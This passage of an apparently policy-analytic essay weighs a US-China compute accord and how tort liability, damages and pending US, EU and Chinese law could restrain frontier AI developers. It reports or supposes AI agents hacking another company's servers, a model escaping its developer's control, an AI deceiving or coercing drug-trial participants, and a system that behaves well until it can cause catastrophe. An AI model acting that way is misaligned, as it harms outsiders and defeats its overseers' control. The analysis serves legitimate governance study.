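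The United States could pace development at home first without Beijing's consent. American companies could slow down, let evaluators in and develop auditing methods that a later treaty could use. If the United States is ahead, it can slow down somewhat without losing its lead, but it is unclear by how much. Amodei hopes that pacing could gain a year or two, but Anthropic describes the American lead only as "at least several months". If the lead is six months, a one-year slowdown would more than erase it unless China slows too or chip controls widen the gap. Amodei therefore supports tighter chip controls, but Beijing objects to these more than to any other part of the plan, so they could make an international agreement harder to reach.

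Others want the United States to have a larger lead before negotiating. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. A leader can also spend more time on safety without being overtaken. McGuire's reading of arms control history suggests that China will bargain seriously only once it expects to lose. This strategy is reasonable if there is plenty of time. But China might take many years to reach that conclusion, or never reach it, and American developers would have to keep advancing in the meantime, so the danger could come before an agreement.

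Opponents of any limits make three arguments: limits would delay medicines and growth, they would be unworkable because a rival could hide a training run, and they would serve the companies proposing them. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, accused Amodei of making a case that would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

The accusation of self-interest has some force, since a slowdown agreed among the leading companies would tend to preserve their lead, and audits burden small rivals more. But a rule can benefit incumbents and still be needed, so the accusation doesn't settle whether the danger is real. The first two arguments are stronger against a worldwide ban than against a mild speed limit. Opponents can also quote Amodei, who thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much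 about safety from them. They can make the same argument about today's models and later ones, though the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident is evidence against it.

### Countries that make the chips

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could make an accord much easier or harder to enforce. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments followed the United States in restricting sales of chip-making machines to China, even though China was a large market for their companies. They could do the same to countries outside an accord. Supplier states could even jointly require both superpowers to follow safety rules as a condition of buying chips. That is unlikely, because all four rely heavily on American military protection, and the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML contain American parts.

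These countries would also bear much of the burden. Under MIRI's draft, they would have to put their factories under supervision and might have to produce less, but they would not have a seat on the council that set the rules. South Korea also worries that Beijing could retaliate against the plants in China where Samsung and SK Hynix make some of their memory chips.

Taiwan is also a legal problem. No accord could work without TSMC's factories, but China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would refuse to sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". A compute accord could use the same formula, though arranging Chinese inspections of Taiwanese chip factories would be far more delicate than agreeing on tariffs.

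### Public opinion

Polls show that many Americans want more caution. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, but in a Gallup poll that year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

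Neither result shows that Americans would support a compute accord, because the pollsters didn't ask about letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres or giving up better models while a rival might be cheating. People can want AI to be safer and also want their country to stay ahead. In the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, said that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. This suggests that their concern may be shallow until something goes badly wrong.

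Opposition to new data centres has had more political effect so far. Rugaber and colleagues describe it as local and bipartisan, and the White House meeting in September was partly a response to public fears. But many opponents object to electricity prices or to a building near their homes, and moving the data centre elsewhere might satisfy them without limiting training.

Chinese opinion seems more favourable to AI than American opinion. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The figure is weak evidence of what Beijing would sign, because Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and the government doesn't have to win elections.

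A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators could block it. A president could make an agreement without that vote, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but Donald Trump withdrew from that deal in 2018. China would have good reason to ask how long the United States would stay in a compute agreement.

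## How would the prospect of paying damages change what a developer does?

A compute accord needs at least two governments, but a single country's legislature or courts can make developers pay for harm. The economic case for doing so starts with harm to outsiders. When a developer sells access to a model, it and the customer both expect to gain. If a criminal then uses the model to shut down a power grid, most of the loss falls on people who had no part in the sale. Without liability, neither the developer nor the customer has a financial reason to consider that loss, so the developer will take risks it would avoid if it had to bear the loss.

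Tort law, which covers most private lawsuits except those over broken contracts, can make whoever caused a loss pay for it. Harvard's *Legal Theory* sets out the economic view, in which the goal is to minimise the combined cost of injuries and precautions against them. Some accidents would still happen, because preventing them would cost more than it saved.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could earn $5 billion from a new model that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion. The developer goes ahead if nobody can make it pay for the harm, but if it must pay in full, it expects to lose $5 billion and drops the project, without any official having to judge the model first.

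### Careful projects and fewer projects

Under negligence, everything depends on what counts as reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, expressed the test as a formula. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss. Suppose that for $2 billion the developer could halve the risk to 0.5%. Then B is $2 billion and P × L is 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion, so reasonable care includes the precaution. It would be no defence that other developers skip it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat careless for lacking a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but a receiver cost little compared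 with the lost cargo.

Under negligence, a developer that spends the $2 billion on precautions owes nothing even if the disaster happens. It keeps $3 billion, so it goes ahead. But outsiders still bear an expected loss of $5 billion, so the project leaves the developer and outsiders together an expected $2 billion worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for that remaining risk. After subtracting $2 billion for precautions and $5 billion in expected damages from the $5 billion it earns, it would expect to lose $2 billion and would drop the project.

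*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that this difference is general. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence they pay nothing for those accidents, so liability gives them no reason to drive less. Under strict liability every extra mile adds to the damages they can expect to pay. Taxi drivers would pass the cost on in higher fares, and people would take fewer taxis. Economists say that negligence controls the level of care, while strict liability also controls the level of activity. For AI, the activity might be the number of risky models a company trains or how widely it releases them.

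Strict liability also has a weakness, because victims who expect compensation have less reason to limit their exposure to harm. A bank that was sure of compensation might take basic security measures but still put more of its systems online than is wise. Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives to limit their activity. Strict liability is probably still the better rule for frontier AI, since outsiders can do little about a model they have never heard of.

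American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and would treat frontier AI similarly. The requirement that the activity be uncommon could become an obstacle as powerful models spread. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should drop this requirement.

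The gap between the two rules may be narrower in practice. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that a court can find the decision to release a model careless in itself. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. In the example, giving up the project would cost the developer $3 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so the release is negligent under Hand's formula. But a court would have to be willing to weigh the value of a whole project, whereas under strict liability the developer makes that calculation.

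Strict liability also rewards a developer for finding new precautions. Weil (2024) notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts applying negligence can usually require only established ones. The difference matters for frontier AI because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe.

### Developers that cannot pay

All this assumes that the developer can pay $1 trillion. A company can lose no more than it owns, and its shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested. If p is the chance of harm, H its size and A the developer's assets, the developer expects to pay

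p × (H or A, whichever is smaller)

A developer with $300 billion in assets expects to pay 0.01 × $300 billion = $3 billion in damages. It expects to come out $2 billion ahead, so it proceeds. It also skips the precaution, which would cost $2 billion and save it only $1.5 billion. This is the judgment-proof problem. The table shows the expected result of each choice in billions of dollars, with the best choice in each column in bold.

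| Choice | Everyone together | Strict liability, can pay in full | Strict liability, can pay $300 billion | Negligence, can pay in full | Negligence, can pay $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the project | **0** | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead without the precaution | −5 | −5 | **2** | −5 | 2 |
| Go ahead with the precaution | −2 | −2 | 1.5 | **3** | **3** |

Under strict liability, a developer with less than $400 billion skips the precaution, one with $400 billion to $600 billion takes it and proceeds, and only one with more than $600 billion drops the project.

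As the last column shows, when a developer can't pay in full, negligence can make it more careful than strict liability does, because under negligence the precaution removes the whole $3 billion of expected liability instead of half of it. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer worth less than $1 trillion that must choose between a plan with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the less dangerous plan, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing that plan might persuade a jury that the company had been careful.

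Jury mistakes weaken this effect, but in the example the precaution remains worthwhile unless juries would wrongly blame a careful developer more than two thirds of the time. A larger limitation is that neither rule makes a developer with limited assets abandon the project, although negligence does make it more careful.

### Paying for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil's remedy is to charge for them in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. (Punitive damages are payments beyond the harm that the plaintiff suffered.)

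Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model first causes a minor harm, with damages the developer can afford, in a way that shows it could have caused the catastrophe. The developer with $300 billion already expects to pay $3 billion, which leaves $7 billion of the expected harm uncovered. If a court adds $70 billion to the damages for the minor harm, the developer expects to pay another 0.1 × $70 billion = $7 billion. This brings its expected payment to the full $10 billion, so it drops the project.

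Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages. That is 200 times the actual harm, and American courts are reluctant to allow such multiples. They also generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil thinks state courts could relax both limits but prefers legislation, because developers need to know the rule in advance.

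### What a court would have to estimate

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the extra damages S in a particular case:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for.
- CP is the harm to this plaintiff, and CT is all the payable harm that the developer should have expected to cause.
- EP measures how closely this kind of injury is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EA is the average for all the payable injuries.

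In the worked example, N is $7 billion if it includes only what the developer couldn't pay. An accident with a 10% chance of happening does ten times as much harm as the developer should have expected beforehand, so CP ÷ CT is 10. The example has only one kind of accident, so EP ÷ EA is 1, and S is $70 billion.

CT would be easy to get wrong. Weil suggests estimating it mostly by adding up the harm the system has actually done, but then CP ÷ CT would be 1 and the extra damages only $7 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of paying them, the developer would expect to lose $0.7 billion instead of $7 billion and would go ahead. The drug-trial example has the same problem, because $2 billion is enough only if such a case was certain to occur.

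N is the hardest quantity to estimate. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. The jury would have to judge the risk from what the developer knew or should have known at the time. Random errors would matter little. If half of all juries awarded $35 billion and the other half $105 billion, the developer would still expect $70 billion. A shared bias would be more serious, because if juries consistently put a 1% risk at 0.1%, the extra damages would fall to $7 billion and the project would again look profitable.

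The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a fixed formula in which damages rise steeply with each item on a checklist of warning signs. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil called that formula fairly arbitrary and doubted that it would limit juries' discretion much. His better defence is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury examining a real failure knows more than a regulator did beforehand. That is true, but experts on both sides would still disagree enormously about how close the failure came to catastrophe.

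### Disasters without a warning

The remedy also works only if the smaller cases are likely enough. If the chance of one were 0.5% instead of 10%, the extra damages would have to be $1.4 trillion, far more than the developer owns. The most it could lose in such a case would add only $1.5 billion to its expected bill, bringing the total to $4.5 billion, and the project would go ahead.

A developer might prevent small accidents but leave the risk of a catastrophe untouched. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and replies that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely an injury is linked to the catastrophe. The largest awards would then be for accidents that are hard to prevent without also making the catastrophe less likely. This helps only if such accidents happen, and a system that behaved well until it could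 do enormous damage would cause none beforehand. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the method would then fail.

Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would survive to sue. In the AXRP interview, Weil describes a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh regulations. At that rate, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, so the gamble has an expected cost of $80 billion, even without counting future generations. The company's expected gain is only $50 billion. If a warning case had a 10% chance of occurring, a court would have to award $800 billion in it for the company's expected damages to equal $80 billion. A company with $300 billion would expect to lose at most $30 billion, which is less than its expected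 gain, so it would still take the gamble.

### Proving who caused the harm

Victims must also show where the harm came from. If they could trace it to the developer only 40% of the time, even a developer able to pay in full would expect to pay $4 billion of the $10 billion, and would go ahead. Ramakrishnan points out that, perversely, developers can therefore face lower legal costs for the riskier kind of release, which is letting anyone download the model. That leaves little evidence of who used the model for an attack, whereas a company that runs it on its own servers can keep records of what users do.

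Under negligence, the victim must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, for example that more testing would have prevented it. Weil considers this a strong reason for strict liability, because nobody can reliably trace a model's behaviour to a missing test. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement. When a product lacked a warning, they may presume that the user would have followed one. A federal appeals court has also ruled that when a careless act makes a kind of accident more likely and that accident happens, this is enough to support a finding that the act caused it. These precedents weaken Weil's objection to negligence, but they help less when victims can't tell which company's model the attacker used, and strict liability wouldn't help those victims either.

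When someone misuses a model, it is not obvious that the developer should pay, even if the link between the model and the harm is clear. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal from it. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, which almost no court would accept. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous abilities would cover designing new pathogens but not teaching programming. But finding flaws in software falls in between, and Ramakrishnan argues that classifying it would require the same weighing of risks and benefits as negligence does. The objection is convincing for hacking but less so for pathogens.

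Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators are liable for harm done by third parties if security was inadequate, and would apply the same principle to AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would instead protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if a private body overseen by the government certified them. If the $1 trillion disaster in the example came from such misuse, a certified developer would expect to pay nothing, so any restraint would have to come from the certifier.

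Some contributions to risk are too indirect for any court to hold the developer liable. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up. If OpenAI responded by taking less care and one of its systems hurt someone, Meta would owe the victim nothing.

### Optimists and rivals

The prospect of paying damages affects a developer only to the extent that it believes it is risking a disaster. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion in damages, a developer that puts the chance at 0.1% instead of 1% expects to pay $1 billion on average and goes ahead, even if it could pay the full amount. When there are many developers, the most optimistic one is the most likely to proceed. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme losses instead of preparing for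 them. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also had to assess the risk.

Competition has a similar effect. If being first raised the project's value from $5 billion to $15 billion, the developer would accept the expected $10 billion in damages. The additional earnings might be mostly business taken from rivals, which doesn't benefit society. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the race for market share among the pressures that distort AI companies' decisions, along with overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, also admits that liability may not fully correct a winner-take-all race.

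Unlike a voluntary slowdown, liability applies to every company that harms people in the country, so no company has to trust its rivals to hold back. It works less well against foreign developers with few assets there, because victims may be unable to collect damages. Governments are also harder to deter, because they are often immune from lawsuits and officials have little reason to fear damages they don't pay themselves.

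A large award can also make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing bankruptcy after one accident might take a bigger risk to try to earn its way out, since it has nothing left to lose. Weil's extra damages could contribute to this. After paying $70 billion, the developer in the example would have $230 billion left, so its expected bill for another project with the same risk would fall from $3 billion to $2.3 billion.

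### Danger that begins in training

Kierans and colleagues stress that AI can become dangerous during development, before any customer uses it. A model could escape its developer's control, or a thief could steal it. Outsiders cannot claim damages unless they have been harmed, however careless the training was.

Supporters of liability can reply that a developer that expects to pay for an escape has a reason to secure its laboratory before training starts. Weil would also measure the catastrophic risk from the moment the developer trained or deployed the system, so carelessness at either stage could increase the award. This reply is good for risks that a developer can foresee, but weaker when the developer learns what a model can do only after training it, because a thief might already have a copy.

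Liability may also discourage developers from testing for dangers. A company that tests can use its diligence as a defence, but the results may help plaintiffs prove what caused an injury or show that the company knew of the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially harmful in AI, where society depends on developers to discover the risks. One proposal is to impose extra damages on companies that failed to investigate and disclose harm, or that employed no independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would fully remove the incentive not to investigate.

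### What heavy liability might suppress

So far the example has counted only the developer's earnings as a benefit. Suppose the model also brings $4 billion of benefits to people who don't pay for them, such as patients who gain from research done with it. With the precaution, the project would then leave society $2 billion better off overall. A developer that had to pay in full under strict liability would still expect to lose $2 billion and would drop the project, whereas under negligence it would take the precaution and go ahead.

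Shavell and Weil both answer that governments should subsidise the benefits and still charge for the harm. A $4 billion subsidy would rescue the project. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't affect smaller decisions, such as whether a model should answer questions about safe doses of a medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would have a reason to make the model refuse everyone. This argument against strict liability is strong for ordinary advice but weaker for abilities that few people need and that could kill thousands. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) accordingly argue for different rules for different uses and harms.

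Ball makes a broader historical argument in the newsletter, noting that Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and online platforms all had some protection from lawsuits. These examples don't show that the protection caused the innovation, since legislators may have protected technologies they already considered valuable. Weil argues that liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, but this is true only if courts are reasonably accurate and benefits to outsiders are small or subsidised.

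In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who fears that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Legal fees and frequent small claims would probably burden them more. For catastrophic risks, however, liability favours companies with fewer assets to lose. A start-up with $10 billion in assets would expect to pay only $100 million for the 1% risk in the example, compared with $3 billion for the developer with $300 billion. A law could correct this by requiring developers to prove in advance that they could pay, but then only the richest companies could take on the riskiest projects.

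## What can frontier developers be made to pay for today?

The prospect of damages can influence a developer only if victims could win in court. The United States has no general statute on who pays when an AI model hurts someone. Most victims therefore have to rely on state tort law, which courts developed for railways, machines and medicines. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that few precedents address who must pay for harm caused by a rogue agent, or how careful its developer has to be.

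### Negligence and defective products in American law

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. In the simplest case, a developer's own agents escape from a test and damage a stranger's servers. Because no customer or criminal intervened, the dispute would mostly be about which precautions the developer should have taken, such as cutting off internet access.

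Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But the law doesn't create strict liability, as the website Humanoid Liability notes, so a developer that took reasonable care could still win. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if agents remain risky even when people use them carefully.

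Product liability depends more on what the developer sold than on how it acted. A manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product, and a plaintiff can claim that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate. But in many states, a plaintiff who challenges the design must show that the manufacturer could have sold a safer version at a reasonable cost, which means weighing costs and risks much as in a negligence case.

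Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's records. The hospital could argue that the developer should have made the agent ask before deleting anything. The hospital would have a much harder time arguing that the developer should have trained a smaller model, because courts often refuse to treat a different kind of product as a safer version of the one on sale.

### What the courts have not settled

It isn't clear that a model is a product, since the word traditionally meant a physical object. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, in a case about two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia. The court also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A chatbot is software, but it also produces ideas and advice.

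UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used a chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product where the claim was about its design, but not where it was about the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed that distinction.

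When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal alone is responsible, and courts often agree unless the crime was foreseeable. In 1970, a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord liable for an attack on a tenant in a hallway, because earlier crimes in the building had given the landlord warning. A developer whose own tests show that a model can break into computers has also had a warning. But landlords have a special responsibility for their tenants, and a developer has no such relationship with a stranger whom one of its customers attacks. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse.

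Many victims of an AI cyberattack would lose money without injury or property damage. In negligence cases, courts generally don't compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger. A gas storage field near Los Angeles leaked for about four months from October 2015, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses sued for the trade they lost, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they couldn't recover it, partly because it saw no clear way to limit who else could claim.

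By the same reasoning, if an AI agent shut down a payment network, shops that lost a day's sales would probably get nothing. The network's owner might recover its repair costs if the court counted corrupted data as damaged property. In a large cyberattack, the lost sales could easily exceed the repair costs, so the developer might pay for only a small part of the harm.

### The federal hacking law

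The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is poorly suited to rogue agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove that the defendant's unauthorised access was intentional. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports of the incident would read like an indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

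Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such attacks developers can no longer say they didn't know their agents might do this. The argument is stronger in a negligence suit, where it is enough that the developer should have foreseen the danger. In a prosecution, knowing that agents sometimes hack is not the same as intending a particular break-in.

The Act also lets victims sue, and it covers some financial losses that tort law often doesn't, such as the cost of responding to an attack and revenue lost while a service is down. But it expressly bars suits for the negligent design of software, the claim a rogue agent's victim would most naturally bring. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm suggested two other routes in civil courts, state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and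 deceptive practices.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). In one of the best known, filed in 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claim that ChatGPT's defective design contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of use. The courts may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI should have foreseen this use, and whether a suicide ends the company's responsibility, as American courts traditionally held. If appeals courts answer these questions, their rulings will influence later cases about other kinds of harm.

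Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". When a company deceives consumers, states can usually seek penalties and court orders without proving what caused each person's injury, so these suits may avoid the hardest problem for private plaintiffs.

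All these cases concern harm to individual users, not the scale of training. If OpenAI lost every one, it might have to pay large sums, check users' ages and change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but it could still train a model ten times larger the next year.

### What the administration and Congress propose

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it didn't specify consequences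 for those that don't.

This approach works only if existing law is strong enough, and some of the main supporters of liability think it isn't. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to the law. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds essential gaps, especially for model developers.

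Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 would fill some of these gaps:

| | Hawley-Murphy bill | CLAIM Act | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Developers: no reasonable safeguards, if they knew or should have known the agent could hack. Operators: recklessness | Strict liability | Duty to design against catastrophic risks |
| Who could act | Federal and state attorneys general, and probably victims | Injured third parties | The federal government |
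| Remedy | Criminal penalties and damages | Damages | Block on a model's release |
| Status | Introduced around 1 October | Discussion draft, 7 October | No published text by mid-September |

Hawley first said his bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design. The version he introduced with Murphy is stricter, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover developers that should have known their agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This is close to a negligence standard, but it would carry criminal penalties, and Murphy said executives could go to prison. American law rarely imprisons people for harm they merely should have foreseen, so the criminal penalties may meet the most resistance.

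The bill covers only hacking. A developer could comply by limiting its models' hacking skills or by adding monitoring, without training any less. Limiting those skills would probably also make the models worse at repairing software.

Trahan's bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, would make developers strictly liable. It is the only one of the three that would make developers pay for harm they took reasonable care to prevent. What they would have to pay for would still depend largely on whether the final text covers purely financial losses.

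The Senate talks involve Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to the most capable models and that a company could challenge a block in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators have also debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps.

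The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill whose text the Senate Judiciary Committee published, would settle whether a model is a product by defining AI systems as products. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face claims for defective design and missing warnings. A company that only used the system could ask the court to dismiss the claims against it if the developer was available and solvent.

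The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. The bill would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability onto its business customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes an opposite approach, in which companies receive immunity from lawsuits in exchange for audits and disclosure.

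### When federal law overrides state law

Because victims sue mostly under state law, a federal law that overrides it could remove more liability than it adds. The Senate bill would override state AI laws, Stan reports. The Great American AI Act, a House draft that Trahan released in June with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would override them for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains. The White House may object even to these requirements, since Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes it as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

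A federal law that overrode state tort law could end most victims' claims, while one that overrode only state statutes written for AI would leave them intact. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a March 2026 draft, as overriding some state AI rules but letting states offer greater protection.

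The exact wording matters because courts can interpret an override broadly. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that full federal approval of a medical device barred most state damages claims over its safety. Congress had forbidden states to add their own "requirements", and the Court held that duties under tort law counted as requirements. If Congress used similar words for AI and let an agency clear models for release, a developer could argue that clearance protected it from victims' claims.

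### Europe

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's behaviour. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on national law.

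The EU has passed a new Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defects in products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, and therefore AI, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether to do so. The only software it exempts is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. But only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses, business data, or property used only for business. A person could claim if a defective agent erased their family photographs, but a bank couldn't claim if the same agent shut it down.

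The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The developer may then try to disprove it. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm.

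A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has chosen to exclude this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because some developers would probably argue that a dangerous ability was undiscoverable. Courts would then have to decide how much testing a developer should have done before making that claim.

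National courts are also applying other laws to AI. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the argument that users can check the answers for themselves.

Under the AI Act, developers pay fines to public authorities instead of compensation to victims. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion would risk

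0.03 × €30 billion = €900 million

At MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the computing for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost around $100 million, so a fine could far exceed the cost of one run. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But none of this applies to a developer that fulfils its duties, however large its model.

### China

China controls AI more by requiring permission than by awarding damages. Companies whose public AI services can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and rules from 2023 make them responsible for the content. The Civil Code imposes strict liability for defective products. But in a case about a chatbot's false information on a university, reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product. The user therefore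 had to prove fault, and lost the case.

### Would any of this change a training run?

No liability rule now in force in the United States or Europe gives a frontier developer much reason to postpone or shrink a training run. Damages depend on the harm a model does, and developers can usually reduce that harm more cheaply in other ways. In a hypothetical case, a developer expects to pay $50 million in each of 20 suits like those against OpenAI, or $1 billion in all. If postponing its next model by a month would cost $500 million in sales, the delay would have to prevent half the suits to pay for itself. Changing how the chatbot responds to distressed users would probably prevent more suits for less money.

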